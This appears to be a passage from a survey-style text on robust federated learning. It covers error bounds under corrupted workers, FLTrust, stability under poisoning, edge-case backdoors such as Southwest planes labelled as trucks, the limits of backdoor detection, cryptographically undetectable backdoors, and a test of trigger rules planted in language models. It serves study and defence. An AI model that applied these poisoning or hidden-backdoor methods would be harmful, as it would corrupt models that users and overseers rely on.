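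Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider a server that estimates how often people use each word. Each phone reports k words, and a share ε of the phones is corrupted. Honest phones may differ from the true frequencies, but by no more than η (eta) in the probability of any set of words. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Even with infinitely many phones, no method can get the error below

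2η + ε/√(2k)

with a probability above one half. If 10% of phones are corrupted, each reports 50 words and η is 0.02, the bound is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Longer reports of 5,000 words would reduce the second part to 0.001 but leave the first part at 0.04.

The proof again constructs two different true distributions that produce the same collection of reports when each is mixed with suitable corrupted reports. Longer reports make distributions easier to tell apart, so corrupted phones can hide only smaller differences between them.

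Unlike the floor of Farhadkhani and colleagues, the first part does not shrink as the corrupted share falls. Farhadkhani and colleagues aim for the average of the honest workers, whatever its value, while Qiao and Valiant aim for the true frequencies. Every honest phone might misrepresent those frequencies in the same direction, and removing corrupted phones can't correct that shared error.

Coming near the bound can require many phones. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) mentions an estimator that needs roughly as many phones as the number of possible words divided by ε². For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 10% corrupted phones, that is a million phones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

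### Why it matters who sent each record

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that all honest sources draw their records from the same distribution. An attacker controls a share α of the N sources, and each source supplies m records. For classification, the paper proves that for some problem and some attack, the error rate exceeds α/(8m) with probability above 5%, however many sources take part. With a fifth of the sources corrupted and 100 records per source, this bound is 0.00025.

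If the server merges all the records and doesn't keep track of who sent them, the bound becomes α/(8(1 − α)), or about 0.031 for the same corrupted share. That is 125 times higher, and it doesn't fall however many records each source adds. The increase comes only from losing the grouping of records by source, since the attacker is no stronger than before.

A method that keeps the grouping can do much better. It compares each pair of datasets by looking for the model whose error rates on the two differ most. If that largest difference is small for a dataset and at least half of the others, the method trusts the dataset, and then it trains on all the trusted ones together. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error above the best possible model is at most

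1/√(hm) + α/√m,

where h is the number of honest sources. Take ten sources with 10,000 records each, two of them corrupted. The formula gives 0.0035 + 0.002 = 0.0055, against 0.01 for an honest source that trains alone. So an honest source can gain from sharing data even though some of its partners are malicious. With 1,000 sources and the same corrupted share, the first term falls to about 0.0004, but the second stays at 0.002. Only more records per source will reduce it.

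This result is about how much data a method needs, not how long it takes to run. Searching every possible model for the largest difference may be too slow to be practical.

It also fits the floor of Farhadkhani and colleagues. When honest workers draw m records each from one distribution, ζ² is about σ²/m, so the floor shrinks as m grows. For scattered false records, however, the term (b/m)(σ²/μ) depends on the share of false records. If that share is fixed, the term stays the same as datasets grow, as does the error when the server merges all the data.

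### Poison made only of plausible records

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) examines what an attacker can do to any learning procedure, including one whose participants have different kinds of data. The attacker controls k of the m parties. A number p between 0 and 1 limits how far each controlled party's data may depart from what it would honestly have sent, with p = 1 meaning complete control.

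Choose any bad outcome for the finished model, such as misclassifying a certain patient, and let q be its probability without an attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that some attack can raise the probability to

q^(1 − pk/m).

If the attacker fully controls a fifth of the parties, a 5% chance rises to 0.05^0.8, or about 9.1%. If p is only 0.5, it rises to 6.7%.

The attacker uses correctly labelled records and knows only the data that the parties have shared so far. In an earlier version of the work, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), the attacker influences the result by selecting among records that the corrupted party could have produced honestly. A filter that examines records one at a time can't reject the selected records without also rejecting genuine data. The attack requires a way to simulate the rest of the training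 data, which a real attacker may lack.

The theorem is compatible with the finding that honest sources can learn accurately despite corrupted ones, because its bound depends on q. If q, the chance of the bad outcome, were one in a million for a well-trained model, the theorem would guarantee only that this attack raises it to about 16 in a million. When q is zero, the theorem guarantees no increase.

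### A small trusted sample

All these limits apply to a server that has only what the workers send. In the ten-worker example, suppose the server also has a few trusted records, drawn at random from the honest workers' data. If workers 9 and 10 are corrupted, all of these records will be 0. If workers 7 and 8 are corrupted, a quarter of the honest data are 4s, so a single 4 among the trusted records shows that this is the case. The chance of drawing only 0s would then be 5.6% with ten records and about 0.3% with 20.

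Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study what a trusted sample can achieve when most of the data may be false. Their approach first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is reasonably accurate, and then uses the trusted records to choose among them.

For suitable bowl-shaped losses, one of their theorems gives a list of at most 20 candidates when only a tenth of the records are genuine. The number of trusted records needed to choose among the candidates should be proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of records. For losses that depend on a single weighted sum of a record's features, one trusted record can be enough.

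Trusted records can therefore overcome the limit of one half, but they don't restore the accuracy of clean data. When a tenth of the data are genuine, the error bound for estimating a mean is about 5.5 times the spread of the genuine data, multiplied by a further constant. The method of Charikar and colleagues also requires the trusted records to come from the same distribution as the genuine part of the large dataset.

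### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, apply this idea to federated learning. The server collects a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset, of about 100 examples. In each round it proceeds as follows:

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset and so obtains an update of its own.
2. It gives each worker's update a trust score, equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and its own. If the cosine is negative, the score is 0.
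3. It rescales every worker's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An update at 60 degrees to the server's gets a score of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets a score of 0. Making an update a thousand times longer has no effect. The server leaves its own update out of the average because its 100 examples may not represent the full data well.

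Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, against attackers who knew every worker's data and tailored their messages to the defence. On one version of MNIST, the model misclassified 4% of test pictures when 60% of the workers were malicious, the same error rate as a model trained by plain averaging without an attack.

Their theorem also allows any number of malicious workers, but it explains little of this success. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss and requires the root dataset and all the honest workers' data to come from one distribution. Its error bound contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the root dataset's size. For a simple MNIST classifier with 7,850 parameters and 100 root examples, this factor is about 17. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.8 million trusted examples, enough for the server to train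 without the workers. Any theorem that covers every possible number of malicious workers must have some such limit, because it must also hold when all of them are malicious and the server can trust only the root dataset.

FLTrust scores each update separately, so it does not work with secure aggregation. More importantly, its root dataset must represent the data the model is for. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset doesn't differ too much from the overall training data.

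In the example with ten workers, if the root dataset contains only 0s and the current estimate is 0.5, the server's own update points down. Workers 9 and 10 push the estimate up, so they get a trust score of 0, and the model settles at 0 even if they are honest. If three of ten root records are 4s and the rest are 0s, the model settles at 1.2, the mean of the root dataset. The root dataset alone determines the result because an update to a single parameter can only point up or down. In a large model, the workers can add detail that the root dataset lacks, but only through updates that point in broadly the same direction as the server's.

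Cao and colleagues cite Gboard as a case where collecting a root dataset is feasible, because Google can ask its employees to type with the app. Their typing may well be free of poison, but it could still leave out words and languages that other users type every day.

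## Errors on unseen data under poisoned data and under arbitrary messages

The error floor that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved has the same order for false data as for arbitrary messages. The two kinds of attack can differ in the error they cause on records the model was not trained on, as Boudou and colleagues prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, first titled *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

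### Generalisation error and stability

The generalisation error is the model's average loss on new records from the honest workers' data sources minus its average loss on the honest workers' training records. The optimisation error is the training loss minus the lowest possible training loss. Their sum is an upper limit on how much worse the model does on new data than the best possible model would.

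Boudou and colleagues use stability to bound the generalisation error. Suppose the workers train the model twice, with one honest record changed the second time. The instability is the largest difference this change can make to the loss on any test record, and the generalisation error can't exceed it. This is because a training record and a new record come from the same source and differ only in that the model trained on one of them. If swapping one for the other barely changes the model, the model must do about equally well on both. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) had already used stability to study networks without a server, but it didn't compare arbitrary messages with data poisoning.

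### One altered record among three workers

The main theorems concern a robust rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server considers every group of n − f messages, picks the group whose members are closest together, and averages them. With many parameters, the closest group is the one with the smallest variance in the direction where it varies most. If there are three workers and one may be corrupted, SMEA averages the closest pair.

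Suppose the model is a single number θ, every record is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss on a record is the record times θ. Each worker's gradient is then the mean of its records, whatever θ is. Let C be the length of the largest gradient a record can produce, which is 1 here.

Worker 1 holds ten 0s and worker 2 holds ten −1s. Worker 3 is corrupted, and all its records are 0.95. The gradients are 0, −1 and 0.95, so SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.95, and the server moves θ down by 0.475 times the step size. If one of worker 1's records changes from 0 to −1, its gradient becomes −0.1, which is closer to −1 than to 0.95. SMEA then averages −0.1 and −1 to get −0.55, and θ moves up instead. The same thing happens in every round, so with a step size of 1, five rounds take θ from 0 to −2.375 with the original records and to 2.75 with the altered one, a difference of about 5.1. Under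 plain averaging, the difference would be only 0.17.

For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that the instability of SMEA under data poisoning is at most

2γC²T × (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)),

where γ is the step size, T the number of rounds and m the number of records per worker. For the three workers this comes to 5.5, slightly more than the 5.1 in the example. The second term is present even without an attack, because it is the direct effect of the altered record. They also construct poisoned datasets that reach the same order, so f/(n − f) is the correct rate.

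Plain averaging avoids the first term. Boudou and colleagues note that it is as stable under data poisoning as it is without corrupted workers. But stability is of little use if false data have made the model consistently wrong.

### Why false data have less effect

A poisoned gradient is still the gradient of the real loss function on some record. In the thermometer example, suppose a worker's false reading is 40 and two versions of the model estimate 10 and 12. With a step size of 0.5, that worker alone would move them to 25 and 26. Although the reading is false, the estimates end up closer together. When the loss is smooth and convex, a small enough step on the same data never moves two models farther apart.

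This property leads to the limit above. SMEA selects n − f workers in each run, so at most f workers can be in one run's group and missing from the other's. Workers in both groups can't push the runs apart, except through the small effect of the altered record. Workers in only one group can, but their gradients have length at most C, and the server divides the sum by n − f. They can therefore move the two models at most 2γC × f/(n − f) further apart in each round.

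A data poisoner also can't react to the altered record, because the dataset is fixed before training, whereas an attacker who sends arbitrary messages can send, for example, −100 in one run and 100 in the other.

### Fifteen workers, five of them corrupted

The proof for arbitrary messages uses an attack of this sort. Suppose there are 15 workers and the loss is the same as before. Five honest workers have a gradient of 1 and the other five have −1, so the honest mean is 0. The five corrupted workers all send 2. SMEA must choose ten messages, and it picks the five 1s and the five 2s because their variance is 0.25, while the variance of the ten honest messages is 1. The average of the chosen messages is 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient.

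Now one of worker 1's ten records changes from 1 to 0, and the worker's gradient drops to 0.9. The corrupted workers respond by sending an enormous number instead. SMEA discards their messages, and the combined gradient is −0.01. Altering one honest record out of 100 changes the server's step by 1.51 in every round, whereas under data poisoning the theorem limits the change to at most 1.02. If the corrupted workers had sent −2 instead of the enormous number, the change would have been 3.

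In general, when at least a third of the workers are corrupted, the worst instability from arbitrary messages is at least of order

γC²T × √(f/(n − 2f)).

Dividing this rate by the rate for data poisoning gives (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). With 15 workers, the ratio is 2 when five are corrupted, 2.1 when six are, and about 3 when seven are. The ratio is always 2 when a third of the workers are corrupted, and it rises steeply only as the fraction approaches one half. With 100 workers, it is 2.1 when 40 are corrupted and 5.2 when 49 are. These figures omit constants, so they show how the gap grows but not how much damage to expect.

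Boudou and colleagues also simulated five rounds of training a one-parameter model with 15 workers, each holding one record. They varied the number of corrupted workers from one to seven. Under the best data poisoning, the measured instability closely matched their formula, which rises from 1.4 to 10 over that range. In the other attack, the corrupted workers read worker 1's first message and then all sent the most extreme number that SMEA would still select, upwards or downwards depending on that message. This caused much greater instability, which also grew with the number of corrupted workers. The simulation uses the artificial problem from the proof, so it supports the calculation but provides little evidence about real datasets.

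### From instability to generalisation error

Instability gives only an upper bound on the generalisation error, so more instability need not mean worse results on new data. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case in which the generalisation error is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). In this case, all the honest workers have fixed data except one, whose single record is equally likely to be 0 or −C.

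The three workers illustrate this when each holds one record. Worker 1 draws 0 or −1, worker 2 holds −1, and the corrupted worker holds 0.95. After five rounds with a step size of 1, θ is −2.375 if worker 1 drew 0, and 5 if it drew −1. The difference of 7.375, divided by 8, gives a generalisation error of 0.92. If the server averaged only the two honest workers, θ would be 2.5 or 5 and the generalisation error would be 0.31. The false data make the model depend much more on which record worker 1 drew.

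The division also keeps the generalisation errors small in absolute terms. With ten honest workers, the generalisation error in this construction is a fortieth of the instability under either kind of attack, so the ratio between the attacks is unaffected.

### Compatibility with the equal optimisation bounds

A gap in generalisation error does not contradict the matching bounds of Farhadkhani and colleagues, which concern optimisation error. The gap may also be small relative to the total error. If the optimisation error is 0.50 under both attacks, and the generalisation error is 0.02 under data poisoning and 0.06 under arbitrary messages, the total rises only from 0.52 to 0.56.

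Farhadkhani and colleagues also found comparable errors on unseen data under poisoned data and arbitrary messages, but Boudou and colleagues point out that honest workers in the earlier setting draw fresh records in every round. Training never reuses a record, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues analyse the case where workers go over a limited dataset many times, as hospitals and phones usually do.

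Experiments on real datasets had long shown lower test accuracy under arbitrary messages than under data poisoning. Many of them compared simple label flipping with carefully designed gradient attacks, so weak poisoning may explain the gap. The new theorems show that it can't be the whole explanation, because in some cases a gap remains even when both attackers use their strongest attacks. The theorems don't show how much of the gap in those experiments came from weak poisoning. They also strengthen the case for cryptographic proofs of training, which would limit an attacker to false data.

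### Noise that hides the altered record

The attack on the 15 workers succeeds only if the corrupted workers can detect whether worker 1's record has changed. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when honest workers add random noise to their gradients for local differential privacy.

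A little noise makes training less stable, because the corrupted workers can still detect the record and the noise helps to hide their messages. Beyond a certain level, they can no longer detect it, and further noise makes training more stable. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a privacy level of ε = 0.1 limits the instability to about 0.11, whatever the corrupted workers send (ignoring a small failure probability that the definition allows). At ε = 1 the same formula gives 1.7, which is no limit because two losses can differ by at most 1. Strong noise also raises the optimisation error.

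### Other rules and other losses

The attacks in the proofs are designed for SMEA. The upper limit for data poisoning extends to any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, but nobody has worked out equally damaging attacks for the trimmed mean. SMEA is also slow if the server tries every group of n − f gradients, though a faster variant exists. With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, there are about 17 trillion groups.

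Robust rules in general seem to share the underlying weakness. For models with more than one parameter, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* that only sums with fixed, non-negative weights preserve, for every convex loss, the property that kept the two thermometer estimates from moving apart. A rule that chooses or reweights messages according to their values must therefore fail for some losses. The trimmed mean still preserves the property when the gradient for each parameter depends on that parameter alone. This result explains why robust aggregation reduces stability, but it does not give the size of the gap between the two attacks under other rules.

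The instability also depends on the loss function. With the linear loss in the examples, two runs can drift apart indefinitely. With a strongly convex loss, each step pulls them back together, so the instability stops growing with the number of rounds. For such losses, the upper limit for data poisoning is of order f/(n − 2f), but Boudou and colleagues give no matching attack with arbitrary messages, so their proof of a gap does not carry over. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, they give only upper limits. The limit is lower for data poisoning, but that alone doesn't prove that arbitrary messages are worse.

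These are also worst cases in which the honest workers disagree as much as they can. Suppose instead that the typical distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean is only a tenth of C. With 15 workers, five of them corrupted, the limit for arbitrary messages falls to about 0.57 per round, leaving out the direct effect of the altered record. This is below the limit of 1 for data poisoning. Data poisoning is a special case of arbitrary messages, so the lower limit applies to both, and the theorems no longer establish a difference between them.

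### When fewer than a third are corrupted

SMEA restricts the attacker more when fewer than one third of the workers are corrupted. Suppose two of ten workers are corrupted, and the honest workers send four gradients at 1 and four at −1. SMEA must select eight messages. The two corrupted messages and the four honest ones at 1 make only six, so any selection that includes both corrupted messages must also include at least two honest ones at −1. If the corrupted messages are too extreme, the eight honest ones are closer together, and SMEA selects those instead.

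Boudou and colleagues found an attack that changes the server's step by 0.67 per round in this case, compared with a limit of 0.5 for data poisoning, again excluding the altered record's direct effect. The upper limit for arbitrary messages is 2.67, so the worst case is somewhere between 0.67 and 2.67. They conjecture that the worst case has the same order as the lower figure, f/(n − 2f). That rate is less than twice the rate for data poisoning when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted.

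The unsettled range is widest, in relative terms, when only a small share of workers is corrupted, as seems realistic for phones. With one corrupted worker in 1,000, the conjectured rate is almost the same as the rate for data poisoning, while the proved upper limit is about 63 times higher.

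## Rare inputs and hidden triggers that ordinary tests miss

Error floors and generalisation bounds concern a model's average error over all its inputs. An attacker who targets only a few inputs can leave that average almost unchanged. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed how workers in federated learning can do this by mislabelling examples that few other workers have.

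Earlier researchers found that backdoors planted through data alone did not work in federated learning, because the server averages a corrupted worker's update with many honest ones. If a corrupted worker mislabels pictures of green cars, for example, and honest workers also hold such pictures, the honest workers' gradients correct the false label. Wang and colleagues therefore used "edge cases", inputs that occur very rarely. They excluded inputs that never occur, since a detector can recognise those more easily.

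### Southwest planes labelled as trucks

They tested five tasks:

| Task | Workers (picked per round) | Rare inputs | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | people in traditional Cretan costume | a class picked at random |
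| Mood of tweets | 1,948 (10) | positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 (100) | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

The attacks needed few false examples, such as 66 handwritten 7s or 200 tweets. Every run started from a model that had already learned the main task.

Wang and colleagues corrupted between 0.5% and 5% of workers and report that 0.5% to 1% is enough to plant a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is a single worker, which the server picks about once in 20 rounds. On Reddit, it is 400 people. These shares are high for a phone app, where Shejwalkar and colleagues put the plausible ceiling for poisoned data at 0.1%. But in another test, where a corrupted worker took part at fixed intervals, the backdoor slowly took hold even at the lowest rate, one round in 100. With ten workers per round, that is one message in 1,000,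 or 0.1%.

### Data-only attackers and attackers who alter the model

In the tests of defences, one corrupted worker took part in every tenth round. The weaker attacker controlled only its data and trained as instructed on a false dataset. The stronger attacker also controlled its update and kept it close to the current model. Krum, which is stricter than Multi-Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

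| Defence | Attacker who only poisons data | Attacker who also alters the update |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounding | backdoor succeeds, but more slowly | backdoor succeeds |
| Geometric median | backdoor succeeds, but more slowly | backdoor succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | fails on pictures, succeeds on tweets | backdoor succeeds |
| Krum | fails | backdoor succeeds |

Training on the false dataset usually produced an abnormally large update, which Krum and Multi-Krum rejected. Norm-bounding only shrinks such an update, so the attacker could still build up the backdoor over several rounds. Krum made the stronger attack more damaging, because when it selected the poisoned update, it discarded every honest one.

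The stronger attacker can therefore get these backdoors past the standard defences. Results are mixed for a worker that controls only its data, and Wang and colleagues list their attack's failure against Krum and Multi-Krum as a weakness.

*Defending the Edge* (2025) reports results for the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, with every worker's data drawn from the same distribution and 100 rounds of poisoning. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 89.8% of its targets. FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from trusted data, cut this to 9.7%. RLR cut it to 2.8%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.7% to 79.3% when nobody attacked. Multi-Krum cut it only to 84.3%. It performed far worse than in the data-only tests of 2020, possibly because the attackers were more numerous or did more than mislabel data.

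The attack remains a common benchmark. *TASER* (2026), a defence for swarms of drones that train a model together, uses it as one of its two test attacks.

### Honest workers with rare pictures

Krum stops the data-only attack, but it can also reject updates from honest workers who hold the same rare inputs. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Southwest pictures to the attacker and, with correct labels, to ten honest workers. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

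In another experiment, an honest worker held 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum excluded both the attacker and this worker, and the model then did badly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. Adding noise to the model also weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on honest pictures, with a larger drop for Southwest planes than for other pictures.

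Examples of the rare input held by honest workers help defend against the backdoor. The backdoor weakened as Wang and colleagues moved more of the Southwest pictures from the attacker to honest workers, though it was still fairly strong when honest workers held half of them. A server that filters out unusual workers may therefore discard the only data that could correct the false labels.

### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

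Suppose the affected inputs make up 0.1% of all cases. Even if the model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test with 10,000 items and a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 points. The largest possible effect of the backdoor is a third of the ordinary sampling error. To make 0.1 points equal to two standard errors, the tester would need 360,000 items, and would also have to know exactly how accurate the clean model would have been.

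Testing each class separately exposed the flipped labels that Tolpegin and colleagues studied, but it helps much less when so few inputs are affected. If all the affected inputs belong to one of ten equally common classes, they are 1% of that class. Recall for the class then falls by at most one point, which is close to the standard error of about 0.95 points on its 1,000 test items.

Yet the 10,000 items include about ten affected ones. A clean model would get around nine of these right, and the backdoored model none. The problem would be immediately obvious to anyone who knew which ten to check, so the difficulty is finding them. If affected inputs are rarer, say one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

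If a trigger never appears in the test set, the model's errors on it do not lower test accuracy. This is true of a small mark that the attacker adds to pictures later, and of the Southwest planes, which are absent from CIFAR-10's test set. *Defending the Edge* reports that the undefended model's ordinary accuracy was 88.1% with the backdoor and 88.7% without any attack. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) adds that training accuracy is no better as a warning, because the model also fits the poisoned examples well.

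### Searching the network itself

A defender might instead examine the finished network. Wang and colleagues consider a defender who has both the network and a second function that gives the correct output for every input. They prove that deciding whether the two differ anywhere is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. It turns any such puzzle into a network and a correct function that differ somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An efficient test for differences would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently too.

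This statement is about the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a network that learned to call some planes trucks may not be one of them. The definition is also broad enough to count every ordinary mistake as a backdoor, so almost any real classifier would have one.

A second result concerns search by gradients, where the defender changes an input step by step in whichever direction alters the output. For example, the correct function might be zero unless the average pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.75, while the network always outputs zero. If an input has 784 independent random pixels, the chance that the two functions differ on it is below one in 10⁴². Everywhere else both functions are flat, so the gradient can't guide the search. (The paper's sketch sets the threshold at 0.5, which half of all random inputs exceed, so the argument needs a higher one.) But someone who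 tried a completely white picture would find the difference at once. The result rules out blind search, but not search by a defender who can guess what an attacker wants.

Wang and colleagues also link backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model. They prove that if such examples exist for a network, a small change to the weights of one layer can plant a backdoor without affecting the other training examples. The proof requires that layer to have at least as many inputs as there are training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, so an attacker who controls only the data would still have to find false examples that lead training to those weights.

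### A hat on a cat

A server with access to the training data could search it for poisoned examples, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no one can identify such examples without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels as "cat", so the poisoned pictures were plausible and correctly labelled. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify a picture as a cat whenever somebody added a hat to it.

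Some triggers occur naturally, without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet model likely to predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. If a detector finds many pictures of cats in hats, an attacker may have added them or some owners may have dressed up their cats, and the dataset could be the same in both cases. The earlier example of ten workers with two right answers has the same problem, with a number in place of a visual feature.

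Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their attacker is a good model of a corrupted worker because it replaces part of the training data, while the training itself is honest. The detector must work against every possible attack. It may even see all the training data and know the exact distribution of clean records.

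For example, suppose clean records are equally likely to take any of a million values, and the attacker draws records from a secret set of 1,000 of those values. Any single poisoned record could have come from an honest worker, so a detector without access to the secret set can only check whether some values repeat too often. By the theorem, even if all the records are poisoned, any detector needs at least 40 of them to keep its error rate at or below 10%.

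The number of records needed for detection grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible records. For pictures the size of those in MNIST, it exceeds 10⁹⁴², while MNIST has 60,000 training pictures. If the number of possible records is infinite, then for any detector there is an attack that reduces it to guessing.

The theorem allows clean data to have any distribution, including ones that look like static. Real photographs have far more structure, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can work against particular kinds of attack. They also note that most papers on detectors test only backdoored models and don't report how often the detector flags a clean one.

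### Detectors and the assumptions behind them

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

- **Poisoned examples look different inside the network.** An attacker who knows about the defence can choose examples that don't.
- **The trigger is small or has a particular shape.** A hat breaks this assumption.
- **Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones.** Correctly labelled poison can break this assumption.
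- **Common features are enough for good accuracy.** The defence can then ignore anything that appears in only a few examples, but real models need rare features too.

The last assumption matters most for edge cases, because a model that ignores rare features may never learn to recognise a Southwest plane correctly.

Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data: each extra example containing it changes the model's answers more than an extra example of any other feature would. To measure these effects, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training picture affects the answer on every other. The detector then searches for a group of pictures that strongly support one another and removes the highest-scoring tenth.

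The removal worked in all eight tests. In one, 1.5% of the training pictures carried a trigger and a false label. After the removal, the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Across all eight tests, accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

The assumption failed at first in a test where 5% of the pictures were poisoned. The half of the dataset used for training already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved this, but a defender who didn't already know which pictures were poisoned might not have noticed the failure. The method also needs the training examples, which a federated server doesn't have.

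### When the trainer is the attacker

The strongest impossibility results concern an attacker who trains the model, not a compromised worker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The company can later tell a customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

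One way to build a hidden trigger is to add a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Testers can't find an input that makes the model misbehave, however many queries they make, unless they break the signature scheme. They may notice the signature check if they read the model's code.

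The second construction withstands even that. It uses a network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one if certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are as hard as experts believe. Much modern cryptography is based on these problems.

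In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend this to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, where even a defender with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling backdoored models from clean ones. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. A weakness of the 2022 construction based on random numbers, they note, is that someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

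A worker that controls only its data can't use either method, because it doesn't choose the network's design or its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because statistical methods can find traces of it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, which affects the model only indirectly, from tampering with its weights. In distributed learning, these results apply most directly to a dishonest server or to whoever supplies the starting model.

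*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can plant a secret rule for which inputs are triggers using only the labels of training examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can reconstruct it. Training has to learn the rule from those labels, so the defender could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it. Tests on four language models agreed. Attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

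The theorem assumes that the defender has full access to the model and, more importantly, a supply of inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers. A server that doesn't know a backdoor exists doesn't have these labeled inputs. The theorem also excludes attackers who tailor the inputs to the secret rule. It applies to reconstructing a known backdoor, for instance after an incident, so it doesn't conflict with the limits on detection.

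### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs even if no one can see them.

A user can usually get the correct sum from a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n = 100, so that only the last two digits count, and the program is wrong about 17 + 25. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The program answers 77 and 65, and when asked to add those, it answers 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

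To apply the same approach to a machine-learning model, the defender queries it on random inputs related to the one in question and combines the answers. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't predict which ones the defender will query. But the defender needs to know how the correct answers are related, as with addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function mostly determined by a few simple patterns. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for recognising planes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help real systems.

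A simpler method, which the 2022 paper analyses, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input by less than the noise does. It offers little protection against edge cases, because the attacker doesn't change the input at all. The model has learned to label all Southwest planes as trucks, and slight noise doesn't stop it from recognising a Southwest plane.

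### Whether honest training erases a backdoor

If the attacker leaves, honest updates may overwrite the backdoor. Tolpegin and colleagues saw honest updates undo the effect of flipped labels, but the honest workers in that case held plenty of correctly labelled pictures of the same class. With a rare input or an artificial trigger, honest workers may have no examples that contradict the false answer.

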